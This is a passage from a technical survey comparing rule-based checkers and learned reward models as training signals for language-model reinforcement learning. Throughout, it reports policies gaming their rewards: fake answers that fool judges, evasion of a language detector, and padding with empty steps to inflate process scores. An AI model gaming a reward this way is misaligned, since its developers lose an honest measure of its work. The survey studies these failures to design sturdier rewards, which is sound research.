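| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 14% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 31% | 0.641 |
| Uses rules with one rule missing | 2–4% | 0.875, 0.840 |

The rewards in the third and fourth rows have no penalty for extra features, so the policy learned to name more of them. In one run, the reward that checks whether the named features are sufficient reached 0.940 on new cases, while the true score fell to 0.667. With the reward for the decision alone, nearly every answer had the right decision, so 137 of the 150 steps gave the policy nothing to learn from.

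Errors that favoured the policy did more damage on average than random errors. The reward that didn't account for padding ranked the worse answer higher 21% of the time, and training on it gave a result about 0.22 worse than training on the exact reward. Training on a reward with 30% of features misread gave a similar result, although that reward ranked the worse answer higher 31% of the time.

One reward used a language model to identify the features an answer named, and a program did the rest of the scoring. Training on this reward gave a final score of 0.865, level with the exact reward. An audit had found that the reward preferred the worse answer only 9% of the time and tended to score answers too low. A judge that only identifies features gives a policy much less to exploit than one that decides whether the whole answer is good.

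A second implementation reproduced the direction of the effect but not its size. The reward that overlooked padding lowered the true score in all ten new runs, but by 0.017 to 0.096 instead of the original 0.218. Changes to the model, its numerical precision and the amount of training didn't explain the difference.

### What false rejections cost

False rejections can slow or stop learning. Gupta and Joshi compare two of Xu and colleagues' mathematics runs. The policy scored 51.8 when the matcher's false rejections were left uncorrected and 54.5 when a model corrected them.

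When a checker rejects answers based on how they look, a policy can often learn to avoid rejection. In an extreme test, Egashira and colleagues had the checker reject every answer in English. Nearly all correct answers failed at first. Qwen switched to Chinese and then learned the arithmetic, while OLMo learned to confuse the language detector. Accuracy eventually recovered, but a user who wanted an answer in plain English would have been worse off.

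The policy can't avoid rejections that depend on the problem. If a checker rejects every answer in some field, the policy gets no reward there and learns nothing from those problems.

It isn't settled whether random false acceptances or random false rejections do more harm. Rad and colleagues found false acceptances more harmful in code, but *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* cites a study of grade-school mathematics that found the opposite. Egashira and colleagues found that the answer differed even between models. Qwen reached 84.1% when half of the correct answers were rejected at random and 82.2% when half of the wrong answers were accepted instead. OLMo reached 80.0% and 87.4% under the same conditions, and false rejections lowered its score more than twice as much as false acceptances did.

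### Does it matter more whether the policy can trigger an error?

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that an error's harm depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. In one run they cite, flipping the verdicts on 40% of the problems lowered the final MATH-500 score only from 75.9% to 72.0%. By contrast, the "python" flaw ruined both base models in the arithmetic experiments. It had no effect on a third model, which had already been trained to follow instructions and never wrote the word.

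Egashira and colleagues also compared a checker that accepted numbers slightly above or below the right answer with one that accepted errors in only one direction. The one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but training on it gave worse results, especially for OLMo. It probably taught the policy to aim too high or too low.

The most direct test came in November 2026. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, asked which of a judge's flaws a policy would exploit first. They looked at 14 kinds of empty or fake answer and calculated what they call exposure:

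$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat p \times \text{FPR}$$

A kind of fake answer earns about *N* × *p̂* × FPR rewards per training step, where *N* is the number of answers per step, *p̂* is the share of the policy's answers that are of that kind, and FPR is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. With 256 answers per step, a fake that the policy writes 2% of the time and the judge accepts on 61% of problems would earn about 3.1 rewards per step. A fake that the judge accepts on 90% of problems, but that the policy writes only 0.5% of the time, would earn about 1.2.

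The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of Lyu and colleagues' 36 main training runs. The fake with the highest exposure came first in all 12. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the correct fake in 6 of those runs, and the policy's habits alone did so in 2. For six further runs, the researchers chose pairs of fakes for which exposure and one of the simpler measures gave different predictions, and the prediction from exposure was correct in all six.

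Their results also help explain why Huang and colleagues' more accurate judge was easier to exploit. This trained judge accepted two of the fakes on 63% and 61% of problems, while the model it was trained from accepted them on 13% and 37%. In the new runs on hard problems, policies exploited the trained judge in all three attempts and the original model in one. Accuracy on ordinary answers was worse than chance at predicting which flaws policies would exploit.

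All 12 cases occurred on hard problems, where a fake answer is often the only accepted one in its group, so GRPO gives it a large advantage. On easy problems, correct answers in the group earn the same reward, so the fake answer's advantage is smaller.

Only 19 of the policy's 174,760 natural answers were fakes, so Lyu and colleagues first taught it to write them. Without this preparation, no exploitation appeared in 300 steps, even with a very vulnerable judge. Exposure predicts only what the policy exploits first, and in several runs a fake that the judge accepted more often took over later.

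The frequency of errors therefore still matters. Training depends on how often the policy writes a particular kind of wrong answer and how often the signal accepts it. An overall error rate doesn't measure this, because it averages over all the answers in an audit.

Errors can hurt training even when no policy can trigger them. Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points in El Mansouri and colleagues' runs, depending on the model, although unusual training settings account for part of this. In another study, researchers replaced correct reference answers with the model's own mistakes. Performance fell by 1.5 points when they did this for 10% of problems and by 9.8 points when they did it for all of them.

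The worst failures came from behavior that the policy could repeat on almost any prompt and that replaced solving the problem. Being able to trigger an error isn't enough to cause a collapse. "Certainly" was easy to write, but the policy kept most of its arithmetic ability. The leaky tests accepted the same wrong program every time, but each task had its own weakness, so probably no single habit would have worked across tasks.

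This evidence comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few policies had more than 32 billion parameters. Larger policies may find exploits that smaller ones do not.

When the two signals disagree during training, the pattern of the disagreements is therefore more informative than their number. If the disagreements share a feature that is becoming more common in the policy's answers, the signal used in the reward is probably at fault, even if it did well in an earlier audit. If they share no feature and their rate is steady, error rates measured on the policy's recent answers are a better guide to which signal to trust. Exploitation can also produce no disagreement, as when wrong answers in Zhou's work convinced judges that were not part of the reward, so the developer should also audit some answers on which both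 signals agree.

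## Training comparisons in which one signal replaces the other

Several groups have trained the same policy on the same problems with two different rewards, test results and the scores of a reward model that learned from test results. The test results didn't always work better, even though a reward model can only approximate them and the policy can exploit its mistakes.

In an early case, Zhu, Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek (*DeepSeek-Coder-V2*, 2024) trained a coding model with GRPO on about 40,000 code and mathematics prompts. Every code prompt came with tests that could supply a pass-or-fail reward, but some had only a few tests, and the researchers expected that reward to be noisy. They trained a reward model on the test results and compared the two rewards on in-house sets of LeetCode problems. The policy trained on the reward model did clearly better, so they used the reward model from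 then on. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison because the problem sets were private.

### CodeScaler

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made a fuller comparison in *CodeScaler*. They first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on pass or fail results for DeepCoder, a set of 24,000 programming problems with verified tests. The model wrote eight programs per problem, and they kept those from the last 150 of the run's 250 steps. They then paired programs for the same problem, preferring one that passed every test to one that failed any, which gave 52,574 pairs. For about 30% of the data, they added a pair whose rejected program solved a different problem, so that good code for the wrong task would score badly. Finally, they trained an existing preference model, Skywork-Reward-V2, on all the pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

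Running a program exposes broken code automatically, but a reward model may score it highly. CodeScaler therefore has a validity rule. An answer must contain a single block of code, and the code must parse. If it doesn't, the reward is 0. A valid program with a raw score of *z* earns

$$\ln(1+e^{z})$$

which is always positive. A raw score of 2 becomes 2.13 and a raw score of −3 becomes 0.05. Without this step, broken code with a reward of 0 would beat a valid program with a score of −3. That would have happened often, since about a third of the raw scores were negative at the start of training.

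Zhu and colleagues then trained new policies on three sets of problems, using either the tests or CodeScaler as the reward. Two of these sets, KodCode and rStarCoder, are synthetic, with tests generated by language models. The table shows the average share of correct programs on four coding benchmarks.

| Training problems | Policy | Before training | Trained on tests | Trained on CodeScaler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
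| DeepCoder | 8B | 24.96 | 37.01 | 38.56 |
| DeepCoder | 14B | 31.79 | 39.12 | 43.35 |
| KodCode | 8B | 24.96 | 33.54 | 35.26 |
| KodCode | 14B | 31.79 | 37.73 | 39.44 |
| rStarCoder | 8B | 24.96 | 35.43 | 36.07 |
| rStarCoder | 14B | 31.79 | 38.42 | 40.60 |

Training with the reward model gave the higher score in all six comparisons. Some of the margins are small enough to be luck. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reports four training runs of another 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on tests alone, and the final scores on one of these benchmarks had a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The 4.23-point margin at 14B and the consistent result across all six comparisons are harder to attribute to luck.

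The benchmarks also score programs by running tests, so clear code does not raise the score, and a wrong program counts as correct if it passes. If anything, this should favor the policies trained on tests, which makes it more surprising when they score lower.

CodeScaler won even though it sometimes disagreed with the tests. Given one passing and one failing program from the training records, it scored the passing one higher 87.9% of the time. Many of the disagreements look like the reward model's mistakes. Programs that scored highest in their group but failed the tests were on average 28% longer than top-scored programs that passed. Among programs that scored lowest in their group, those that passed were half as long as those that failed.

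In one problem, a program is given a row of black and white balls, written as 1s and 0s, and must count the swaps of neighbors needed to move all the black ones to the right. CodeScaler gave a short, correct program 3.97 and a longer, incorrect one 7.53. The longer program counts the swaps needed to move the black balls to the left, so it returns 0 instead of 1 on the input "10", and a single test could have exposed the bug. But the analysis treats the test results as the truth, so it would also count it as an error if CodeScaler gave a program a low score for a real bug that the tests missed.

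A policy could in principle exploit the preference for long code. Zhu and colleagues extended one 8B run from 250 to 650 steps to check for this, and the learned score and measured accuracy both kept rising.

Two older reward models lost to the tests in the same setup.

| Reward | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 29.33 | 35.08 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 33.19 | 38.17 |
| Tests | 37.01 | 39.12 |
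| CodeScaler | 38.56 | 43.35 |

CodeScaler started from the preference model Skywork-Reward-V2. Adding the validity rule to that model raised the 8B result to about 32.0, and most of the remaining improvement came from learning the test results. CodeScaler is therefore a correctness model, and its success is little evidence of whether a score based on human preferences could replace tests. The general preference model, which was the closest to such a score in this experiment, performed worst.

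A reward model can also score programs for problems that have no tests. When Zhu and colleagues added 20,000 such problems to DeepCoder, the 8B policy reached 39.60. Under the same conditions, training with Skywork-Reward-V2 collapsed, and the policy trained with AceCodeRM kept getting worse.

### Mixed results elsewhere

AceCodeRM had done better in its developers' own experiments, though it didn't clearly beat the tests there either. In *AceCoder*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write about 20 tests for each of 124,000 programming questions. A stronger coding model then attempted each question, and the researchers deleted every test its program failed. They used the remaining tests directly as a reward and also to label the pairs for training the reward model. The table gives average scores on coding benchmarks.

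| Starting model | Before training | Trained on AceCodeRM | Trained on tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.6 | 51.5 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2 | 55.3 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 44.4 | 49.1 | 52.3 |

The only large difference favors the tests. It occurred with the base model, where Zeng and colleagues suspect reward hacking. They didn't demonstrate it.

AceCodeRM's labels were also looser than CodeScaler's. A preferred program had to pass more than 80% of its tests and beat the rejected one by more than 40 percentage points. When CodeScaler tried a similar rule with a 70% threshold, its 8B result fell from 38.56 to 37.94, which was still above the result from training with the tests. The looser labels therefore probably explain only part of AceCodeRM's weaker results.

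On larger software tasks, the two signals performed about equally well. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on records of coding agents at work, labeled by whether the agent's final code passed its tests. A policy trained only on the reward model's score solved 20.4% of the tasks in one benchmark of real software issues, compared with 20.0% for a policy trained on tests. On a multilingual benchmark, the figures were 33.0% and 33.3%. The policy trained on the learned score improved faster early in training but then levelled off at a worse result, which they attribute to errors in the score.

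They also found that the common practice of choosing a reward model by how well it picks the best of several attempts can mislead. Two of their early models were almost equally good at this, improving results by 4.7 and 4.5 points, but training went smoothly with the first and became unstable and collapsed with the second. The second model was worse at separating successful attempts from failed ones across the whole range of scores, and its scores were a poorer guide to the chance of success. Training uses the score of every attempt, whereas picking the best one depends only on the top of the ranking.

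Developers often have to write a script by hand to check the outcome of each computer desktop task. *RLAnything* (2026) reports that a policy trained only on a reward model's scores for individual steps outperformed one trained on the results of such scripts. The two rewards differ in more than accuracy, because the reward model evaluates each action and its likely consequences, while a script checks only the end result.

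### Judges as a second opinion on mathematics

In mathematics, the alternative to the checker has usually been a judge that compares the final answer with the reference. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with an answer matcher alone, and then with a judge that reviewed every answer the matcher had rejected. The judge could overturn rejections but not acceptances, so it only partly replaced the matcher. The first two columns give averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and the third gives accuracy on graduate-level science questions.

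| Reward | DeepScaleR | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Matcher alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Matcher and an untrained 1.5B judge | 57.3 | – | – |
| Matcher and the same judge after training | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| Matcher and General-Verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

In the third row, adding a second opinion improved the result by 2.3 points and increased training time by about a quarter. The fourth row uses the trained judge. Among answers the matcher had rejected, training had raised the share of correct ones this judge recognised from 49% to 62%, and had also made its approvals more reliable. But the policy learned to exploit the judge, which accepted a lone symbol or a long stretch of gibberish. On the science questions, the policy ended slightly below its starting point. Each figure comes from the best checkpoint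 of its run, so the table understates how far the exploited runs fell afterwards.

General-Verifier, a judge that other researchers had trained for this purpose, gave good results on all three sets, although it too accepts many fake answers. xVerify, the judge that gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, may be a safer choice. In a further run, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's verdicts throughout, and accuracy on a hard competition matched or exceeded that achieved with nearly all the other checkers.

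The gain from General-Verifier was largest on WebInstruct-Verified, where the matcher makes the most false rejections. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise found that the choice between a matcher and a strong judge mattered most when answers were hard to check. The paper notes that many answers in DeepScaleR are plain numbers, which either kind of checker can handle.

### How a student of the tests can beat the tests

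CodeScaler learned to score programs from test results, yet it worked better as a training signal than the tests themselves. One possible explanation is that a graded score gives the policy more information per sample, since it can rank the program closest to passing above the others even when a whole group fails the tests.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that in ordinary policy-gradient training, the true reward rises slowly if the reward used for training varies little across the starting policy's answers. A more accurate reward model can therefore be a worse teacher. Test results for a problem the policy never solves are an extreme case, because they may be perfectly accurate but never vary.

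A second explanation is that the reward model can compensate for errors in the tests. Because a single model is trained on thousands of problems, it may learn to penalize a kind of fault that some test suites catch, even on problems whose tests miss it. One rStarCoder problem, about arranging flowers, allows inputs up to 30, but its tests stop at 9. A program that tries every arrangement passes, even though it would run out of time on larger inputs. A reward model trained on similar programs that failed other problems' tests could give it a low score. If every test suite left out large inputs, though, the model would learn to accept slow programs.

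Each explanation has support from experiments that rule out the other. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) trained policies to write programs with machine-checked proofs of correctness. The checker breaks each proof into separate obligations, so it can give partial credit for the number that the policy meets. With the same checker and no reward model, partial credit produced a success rate of 93.5% on writing code, compared with 71.0% for pass-or-fail rewards. The difference was much smaller on repairing the annotations that guide a proof, where the rates were 76.7% and 75.2%. In the experiments described earlier, rewarding the share of tests passed gave no reliable gain, so partial credit probably has to reflect real progress towards a solution to be useful.

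Huang and colleagues' result with an untrained judge supports the second explanation. The judge's verdicts were yes or no, like the matcher's, so the 2.3-point gain must have come from correcting false rejections. But the judge hadn't learned from the matcher, so the gain doesn't show that a model can correct the errors of a checker it learned from.

For code, correcting the tests may not help much. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, more thorough tests barely improved held-out results, and the analysis put the likely gain below 1.5 points for all three model families. A reward model that corrected every error in the original tests could hardly have done better in that setting, though the gain might be larger with larger policies and harder problems.

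CodeScaler's results don't show whether it won by correcting the tests' errors. If it did, its lead should have been largest where the tests were weakest. Averaged over the two policy sizes, its lead was largest on DeepCoder, the set with the best tests, at 2.9 points, compared with 1.7 on KodCode and 1.4 on rStarCoder. However, CodeScaler had also learned from DeepCoder's problems, so it may judge them better than the others.

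Graded scores alone were not enough to outperform the tests. Zhu and colleagues trained a second reward model on KodCode's weaker tests and used both models to train policies on rStarCoder problems. The policy trained with this second model averaged 21.2 across three benchmarks, compared with 22.0 for rStarCoder's own tests and 23.7 for the original CodeScaler. Both models gave graded scores, so the difference between them must come from what they had learned. Part of CodeScaler's advantage on the synthetic problems may therefore be knowledge carried over from better tests.

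In Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye's experiment, a judge read each program and predicted which of its three tests would pass, and the reward was the share predicted to pass. This learned signal had little chance to improve on real tests, because it was no more finely graded and the judge's task was to reproduce the test results, not to correct them. The policy's best score was 0.900 with real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. There was only one run per judge, but the differences give a rough idea of how much a learned signal's errors reduce the score when nothing offsets them.

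None of these studies separates the two explanations for the advantage of a reward model trained on tests. Researchers could do so by converting CodeScaler's scores to pass or fail at a fixed cut-off and training a policy on the result. This would remove the graded scores but keep many of the corrections. If the policy still beat one trained on the tests, the corrections would be the likely reason, and developers could get a similar gain from better tests. If the advantage disappeared, a checker that gives sensible partial credit might work as well as the reward model, without giving the policy a learned score to exploit.

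## Rules that add the scores or let the checker decide first

A developer who has both signals can train on both. The simplest way is to add the two scores. Other rules limit how far the learned score can move the reward, or count it only in certain groups of answers. A made-up group of four answers shows how the rules differ. The checker accepts A and B and rejects C and D, but the reward model gives C the highest score.

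| Answer | Checker | Learned score | Advantage, checker alone | Advantage, learned score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | +1.00 | +0.56 |
| B | 1 | −1 | +1.00 | −0.56 |
| C | 0 | 4 | −1.00 | +1.30 |
| D | 0 | −3 | −1.00 | −1.30 |

The signals disagree about B and C, and either signal could be the one that is wrong.

### Plain sums

Adding the two numbers gives rewards of 3, 0, 4 and −3, and advantages of +0.73, −0.37, +1.10 and −1.46. Training would raise the probability of C the most and lower that of B. The learned score wins both disputes because it spans 7 points, while the checker's verdicts differ by only 1. If acceptance were worth 10 points, as in Tülu 3, the rewards would be 12, 9, 4 and −3, and the checker would win. But a raw learned score has no upper limit, so no fixed weight can guarantee that the checker always wins.

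Lambert and colleagues tried adding reward model scores to the checker's reward for Tülu 3. They advised against it because the scores seemed to make the results noisier. Tao and colleagues tried three weightings of a matcher and the reward model AceMath-7B-RM. The resulting policies averaged between 55.9 and 58.7 on four mathematics tests, compared with 58.3 for the matcher alone.

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO, adding a learned score to the checker's reward. They separately tested scores from a correctness model, which rates the whole solution, and a process reward model, which rates each step. The table gives the trained model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems.

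| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% |
| Checker | 30.6% |
| Checker and correctness model | 30.6% |
| Checker and process reward model | 11.2% |
| The same, with Clip | 30.3% |
| The same, with Delta | 30.7% |
| The same, with Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

The correctness model made no difference. It was trained on the same kind of verdict the checker already supplied, and Gao, Xu and colleagues suggest that it added no new information. The weights also limited its influence, because a correct answer earned 5 points and the model could add at most 1.

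The process reward model sharply reduced accuracy, to 11.2% by the end of the first of five passes through the data and lower after that. PPO added the model's score at every step, so a solution could score higher by having more steps. The policy learned to write long strings of short, empty steps, some just a single word or an emoji. One of these solutions received 146 points, so the 5 points for a correct answer made little difference.

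Clip and Delta are two repairs that stop padding from paying. If *r_k* is the process score of step *k* and η is a threshold, they replace it with

$$\text{Clip: } \min(r_k-\eta,\;0)\qquad\qquad \text{Delta: } r_k-r_{k+1}$$

Under Delta, the second-to-last step keeps its own score and the last step gets 0, because the checker already judges the final answer.

Suppose a solution has four steps with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9, which add up to 3.2. Ten filler steps with scores of 0.9 would add 9 to that total. With a threshold of 0.7, Clip turns the four scores into 0, 0, −0.1 and 0, and each filler step also gets 0, so only steps that score below the threshold change the total. Delta turns the four scores into 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0. These add up to 0.9, the score of the first step, and adding filler steps at the end would not change that total. From any later step except the last, the remaining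 rewards add up to that step's own score, so the policy still has a reason to avoid bad steps.

Clip and Delta together beat the checker alone by only 0.9 points. Gao, Xu and colleagues also tried the combination on five other models, and it helped on nearly every measure, but the two repairs mostly undo the harm that the process scores caused. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, found a similar pattern across the literature. Process reward models are often better than outcome-level ones at picking the best of several finished solutions, but their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where policies may exploit them severely.

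Averaging the step scores also stops a policy from earning more just by adding steps. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) does this for agents that analyze data. Its reward is

$$(1-\beta)\,v+\beta\,\bar r$$

where *v* is the checker's verdict, *r̄* is the average step score and β sets the balance. If the process model's score for the last step differs from the verdict, the verdict replaces it. In a ten-step solution, that fixes only a tenth of the learned part.

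An average can still be exploited, because a policy can raise it with easy steps that the process model scores highly. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) added average step scores to the checker's reward, and the policy's answers became longer, more repetitive and less varied. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 47.3 on five mathematics tests, compared with 49.9 when trained on the checker's reward alone. The gap was larger for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which averaged 15.7 instead of 23.6.

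### Sums with a guaranteed order

A developer can add the scores so that no rejected answer outscores an accepted one. Suppose that acceptance adds λ points and that the learned part of the reward always lies between *a* and *b*. The worst accepted answer then scores at least λ + *a* and the best rejected one at most *b*, so accepted answers always score higher if λ is greater than *b* − *a*. Raw learned scores have no limits, so the developer first has to map them to a fixed range.

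Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, did this with the reward

$$r=\sigma(0.5\,s)+(v-1)$$

where *s* is the learned score, *v* is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, and σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry loss, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Accepted answers therefore earn between 0 and 1, and rejected answers between −1 and 0. Within each range, the learned score sets the order.

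Yang and colleagues wanted their reward model to give feedback on the reasoning as well as the final answer. They trained it on 618,000 problems with six solutions each. But they labeled each solution only by whether its final answer matched the reference, so the model could learn about good reasoning only from what correct solutions tend to have in common.

HERO, the method that Tao and colleagues propose, fits the learned scores into two narrow bands, one for each verdict:

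$$\hat r=\begin{cases}-\alpha+2\alpha u & \text{if the checker rejects the answer}\\ (1-\beta)+2\beta u & \text{if the checker accepts it}\end{cases}\qquad u=\frac{s-\min s}{\max s-\min s}$$

The minimum and maximum are calculated from the answers in the group with the same verdict, so *u* is 0 for the lowest-scoring answer and 1 for the highest. In the main experiments, α and β were both 0.05 or both 0.1. When both are 0.05, rejected answers receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted answers receive rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. The table applies both rules to the example.

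| Answer | Qwen2.5-Math reward | Advantage | HERO reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.73 | +1.18 | 1.05 | +1.09 |
| B | 0.38 | +0.58 | 0.95 | +0.90 |
| C | −0.12 | −0.28 | 0.05 | −0.90 |
| D | −0.82 | −1.48 | −0.05 | −1.09 |

Both rules keep B above C, but the Qwen2.5-Math reward gives the learned score much more influence and penalizes C only mildly. Even when a rule always ranks accepted answers above rejected ones, training can make a rejected answer more likely. In a group of eight with A, C and six answers like D, the average reward would be −0.54. C's reward of −0.12 is well above that average, so its advantage would be +0.79.

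### What HERO achieved

Tao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 problems at a time, in groups of eight answers. They compared HERO with its two components, AceMath-7B-RM and a matcher, on six tests. Four have answers that a matcher can check easily, and for the other two, GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference. Before reinforcement learning, the model averaged 48.2 on the easy-to-check tests and 47.1 on the hard-to-check ones.

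| Training problems | Tests | Reward model | Matcher | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Half of each | Easy to check | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Half of each | Hard to check | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

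HERO has the highest average in every row, and also did with a second, weaker model of 8 billion parameters. Two language-model judges that gave yes-or-no verdicts did about as well as the matcher on the easy-to-check tests, with 58.6 and 58.1 after training on easy-to-check problems.

Training with the matcher on hard-to-check problems left the policy scoring slightly below its starting point on the easy-to-check tests. The matcher's rejections of correct answers probably explain only part of this drop. Tao and colleagues selected the hard-to-check problems by having a model attempt each candidate and keeping those where the matcher rejected its answer. Some of those answers must have been wrong, so the set also includes problems that are hard to solve.

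Several ablations changed one part of HERO at a time and used easy-to-check training problems. Their scores on hard-to-check tests come only from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems on which full HERO reached 73.2.

| Version | Easy-to-check tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Best plain weighted sum | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| HERO without extra weight for some prompts | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| HERO with a band for rejected answers only | 61.4 | 68.4 |
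| Full HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |
| Full HERO with a 72-billion-parameter reward model | 62.8 | 71.4 |

HERO kept most of its advantage on the easy-to-check tests when only the rejected answers had graded rewards. Using a reward model ten times as large made little difference. A band of 0.05 worked best on easy-to-check tests, while wider bands helped when the training problems were mixed. On HardVerify-Math, a two-point difference amounts to five problems, so the last two rows may differ by chance.

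The extra weight in the second row is harder to explain. HERO multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by a number that is larger when the learned scores vary more. If GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of those rewards, the number cancels out. Tao and colleagues call the step "advantage reweighting", so perhaps their code applied the weight after the division. If it didn't, the gain of 1.2 points on the easy-to-check tests would have to be noise.

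### When the checker rejects the whole group

The same division removes the effect of HERO's narrow band when every answer fails. All the rewards in the group are then −α + 2α*u*. Subtracting the average removes the −α, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the 2α. If the checker rejects all four answers in the example, their advantages are +0.56, −0.56, +1.30 and −1.30, the same as if the learned score were the only reward. Shrinking the band from 0.05 to 0.0001 would not change these advantages, as long as the band stays much larger than the small constant that implementations add to the denominator. The Qwen2.5-Math reward gives nearly the same advantages, as does any other sum of the two scores, because subtracting the average also removes the shared verdict.

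The band keeps the preference score's effect small if the algorithm leaves out the division. Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves it out, would give the four rejected answers advantages between −0.05 and +0.05, compared with roughly ±0.5 in a group with two accepted and two rejected answers. PPO doesn't rescale each group either, which may be another reason the correctness model in Gao, Xu and colleagues' runs had no visible effect.

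With standard GRPO, HERO trains on the reward model alone whenever the checker rejects every answer in a group. This can help when the matcher can't parse any of the correct answers to a problem, because the learned score can still reinforce them. In a mixed group, a wrongly rejected answer would score at most 0.05. Training on the reward model alone may also explain why HERO finished so close to the reward model on the hard-to-check training problems (56.8 against 55.1), where the checker probably often rejected whole groups.

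But in those groups, nothing stops the policy from exploiting the learned score. Tao and colleagues showed the danger by training with AceMath-7B-RM as the only reward. On hard-to-check problems, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to above 30 in the first 100 steps. Accuracy on MATH500 was about 75% at step 50, below 20% at step 100 and close to zero at step 150. The reward model's 55.1 in the results table probably comes from before such a collapse.

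Tao and colleagues also measured how well AceMath-7B-RM separates accepted from rejected answers in mixed groups. In the median group, a randomly chosen accepted answer outscored a randomly chosen rejected one 92% of the time. That is a good result, but HERO doesn't need the score to separate these answers because the matcher already does. HERO uses the score to rank answers with the same verdict, and the 92% figure doesn't measure how well the score does that.

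Developers can make such groups rarer by choosing their prompts. Yang and colleagues kept only problems on which two to five of eight trial answers were correct. Even so, if the checker accepts a quarter of the policy's answers to a prompt, about 10% of groups of eight will contain no accepted answer.

### Gates

A gate uses the checker's verdicts to decide whether the learned score counts at all. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses scores from a process reward model only when every answer in a group fails, where GRPO would otherwise learn nothing from a hard prompt. If the group contains both accepted and rejected answers, VeriGate is ordinary GRPO. If every answer passes, there is no reward signal. When every answer fails, VeriGate adds each step's score to the scores of all later steps in the same answer. It then subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard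 deviation, which gives each step its own advantage.

Suppose one failed answer has step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and another has 0.9 and 0.2. Adding the scores from each step to the end gives 2.6, 1.7 and 0.9 for the first answer and 1.1 and 0.2 for the second. If these were the whole group, the advantages would be +1.61, +0.50 and −0.50 for the first answer and −0.25 and −1.36 for the second. Both answers open with a step that scores 0.9, but only the first answer's opening step gets a positive advantage, because the steps after it score higher.

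The last step of the first answer also scored 0.9, yet its advantage is negative because nothing comes after it. VeriGate therefore tends to discourage stopping, and extra steps raise the sums for all the steps before them. Gao, Xu and colleagues' policy exploited the same weakness. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a policy gains nothing by shifting or rescaling all the sums for a prompt in the same way, but padding a single answer raises only that answer's sums.

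They trained two Qwen models on mathematics and tested them on six benchmarks. The table shows simple averages of the six scores for the smaller model, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

| Method | Average |
|---|---|
| Process scores as the only reward, multiplied together | 10.0 |
| VeriGate without the gate | 21.7 |
| GRPO with the checker alone | 24.8 |
| Dr. GRPO with the checker alone | 26.6 |
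| VeriGate | 27.8 |

The gate clearly helps, since performance drops by 6 points without it. The process scores add less than the 20% improvement that Agrawal and colleagues report, because that figure averages the percentage changes on the six benchmarks. VeriGate scores 3.0 points above GRPO, mostly because of one competition set, and only 1.2 points above Dr. GRPO, which uses no learned score. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gain over GRPO is 1.6 points.

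A gate also restricts the learned score little when problems are hard. Before training, the smaller model produced no accepted answer for 45.6% of the prompts in MATH and 82.9% of those in DAPO-MATH, a harder collection. The DAPO-MATH share was still 78.2% after one pass through the data. On a set like DAPO-MATH, the process reward model would control most of the updates at first. Agrawal and colleagues found that its scores matched correctness reasonably well on easier problems but much less well on DAPO-MATH, so the gate would give the learned score more control on problems where it is less reliable.

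A second process reward model, which had played no part in training, also scored the policies' answers. When the first model's scores were the only reward, answers averaged 0.51 from that model and 0.03 from the second, a clear sign of exploitation. VeriGate's answers averaged 0.20 from the first and 0.14 from the second. However, both policies got less than 2% of these answers right, so VeriGate's reasoning scored higher with the second model without being more successful.

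Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior-GRPO*, set the gate the other way round, so that the learned score counts only for accepted answers. Their policy writes out its reasoning and then a program. The reward is

$$R = f + v + v\,t$$

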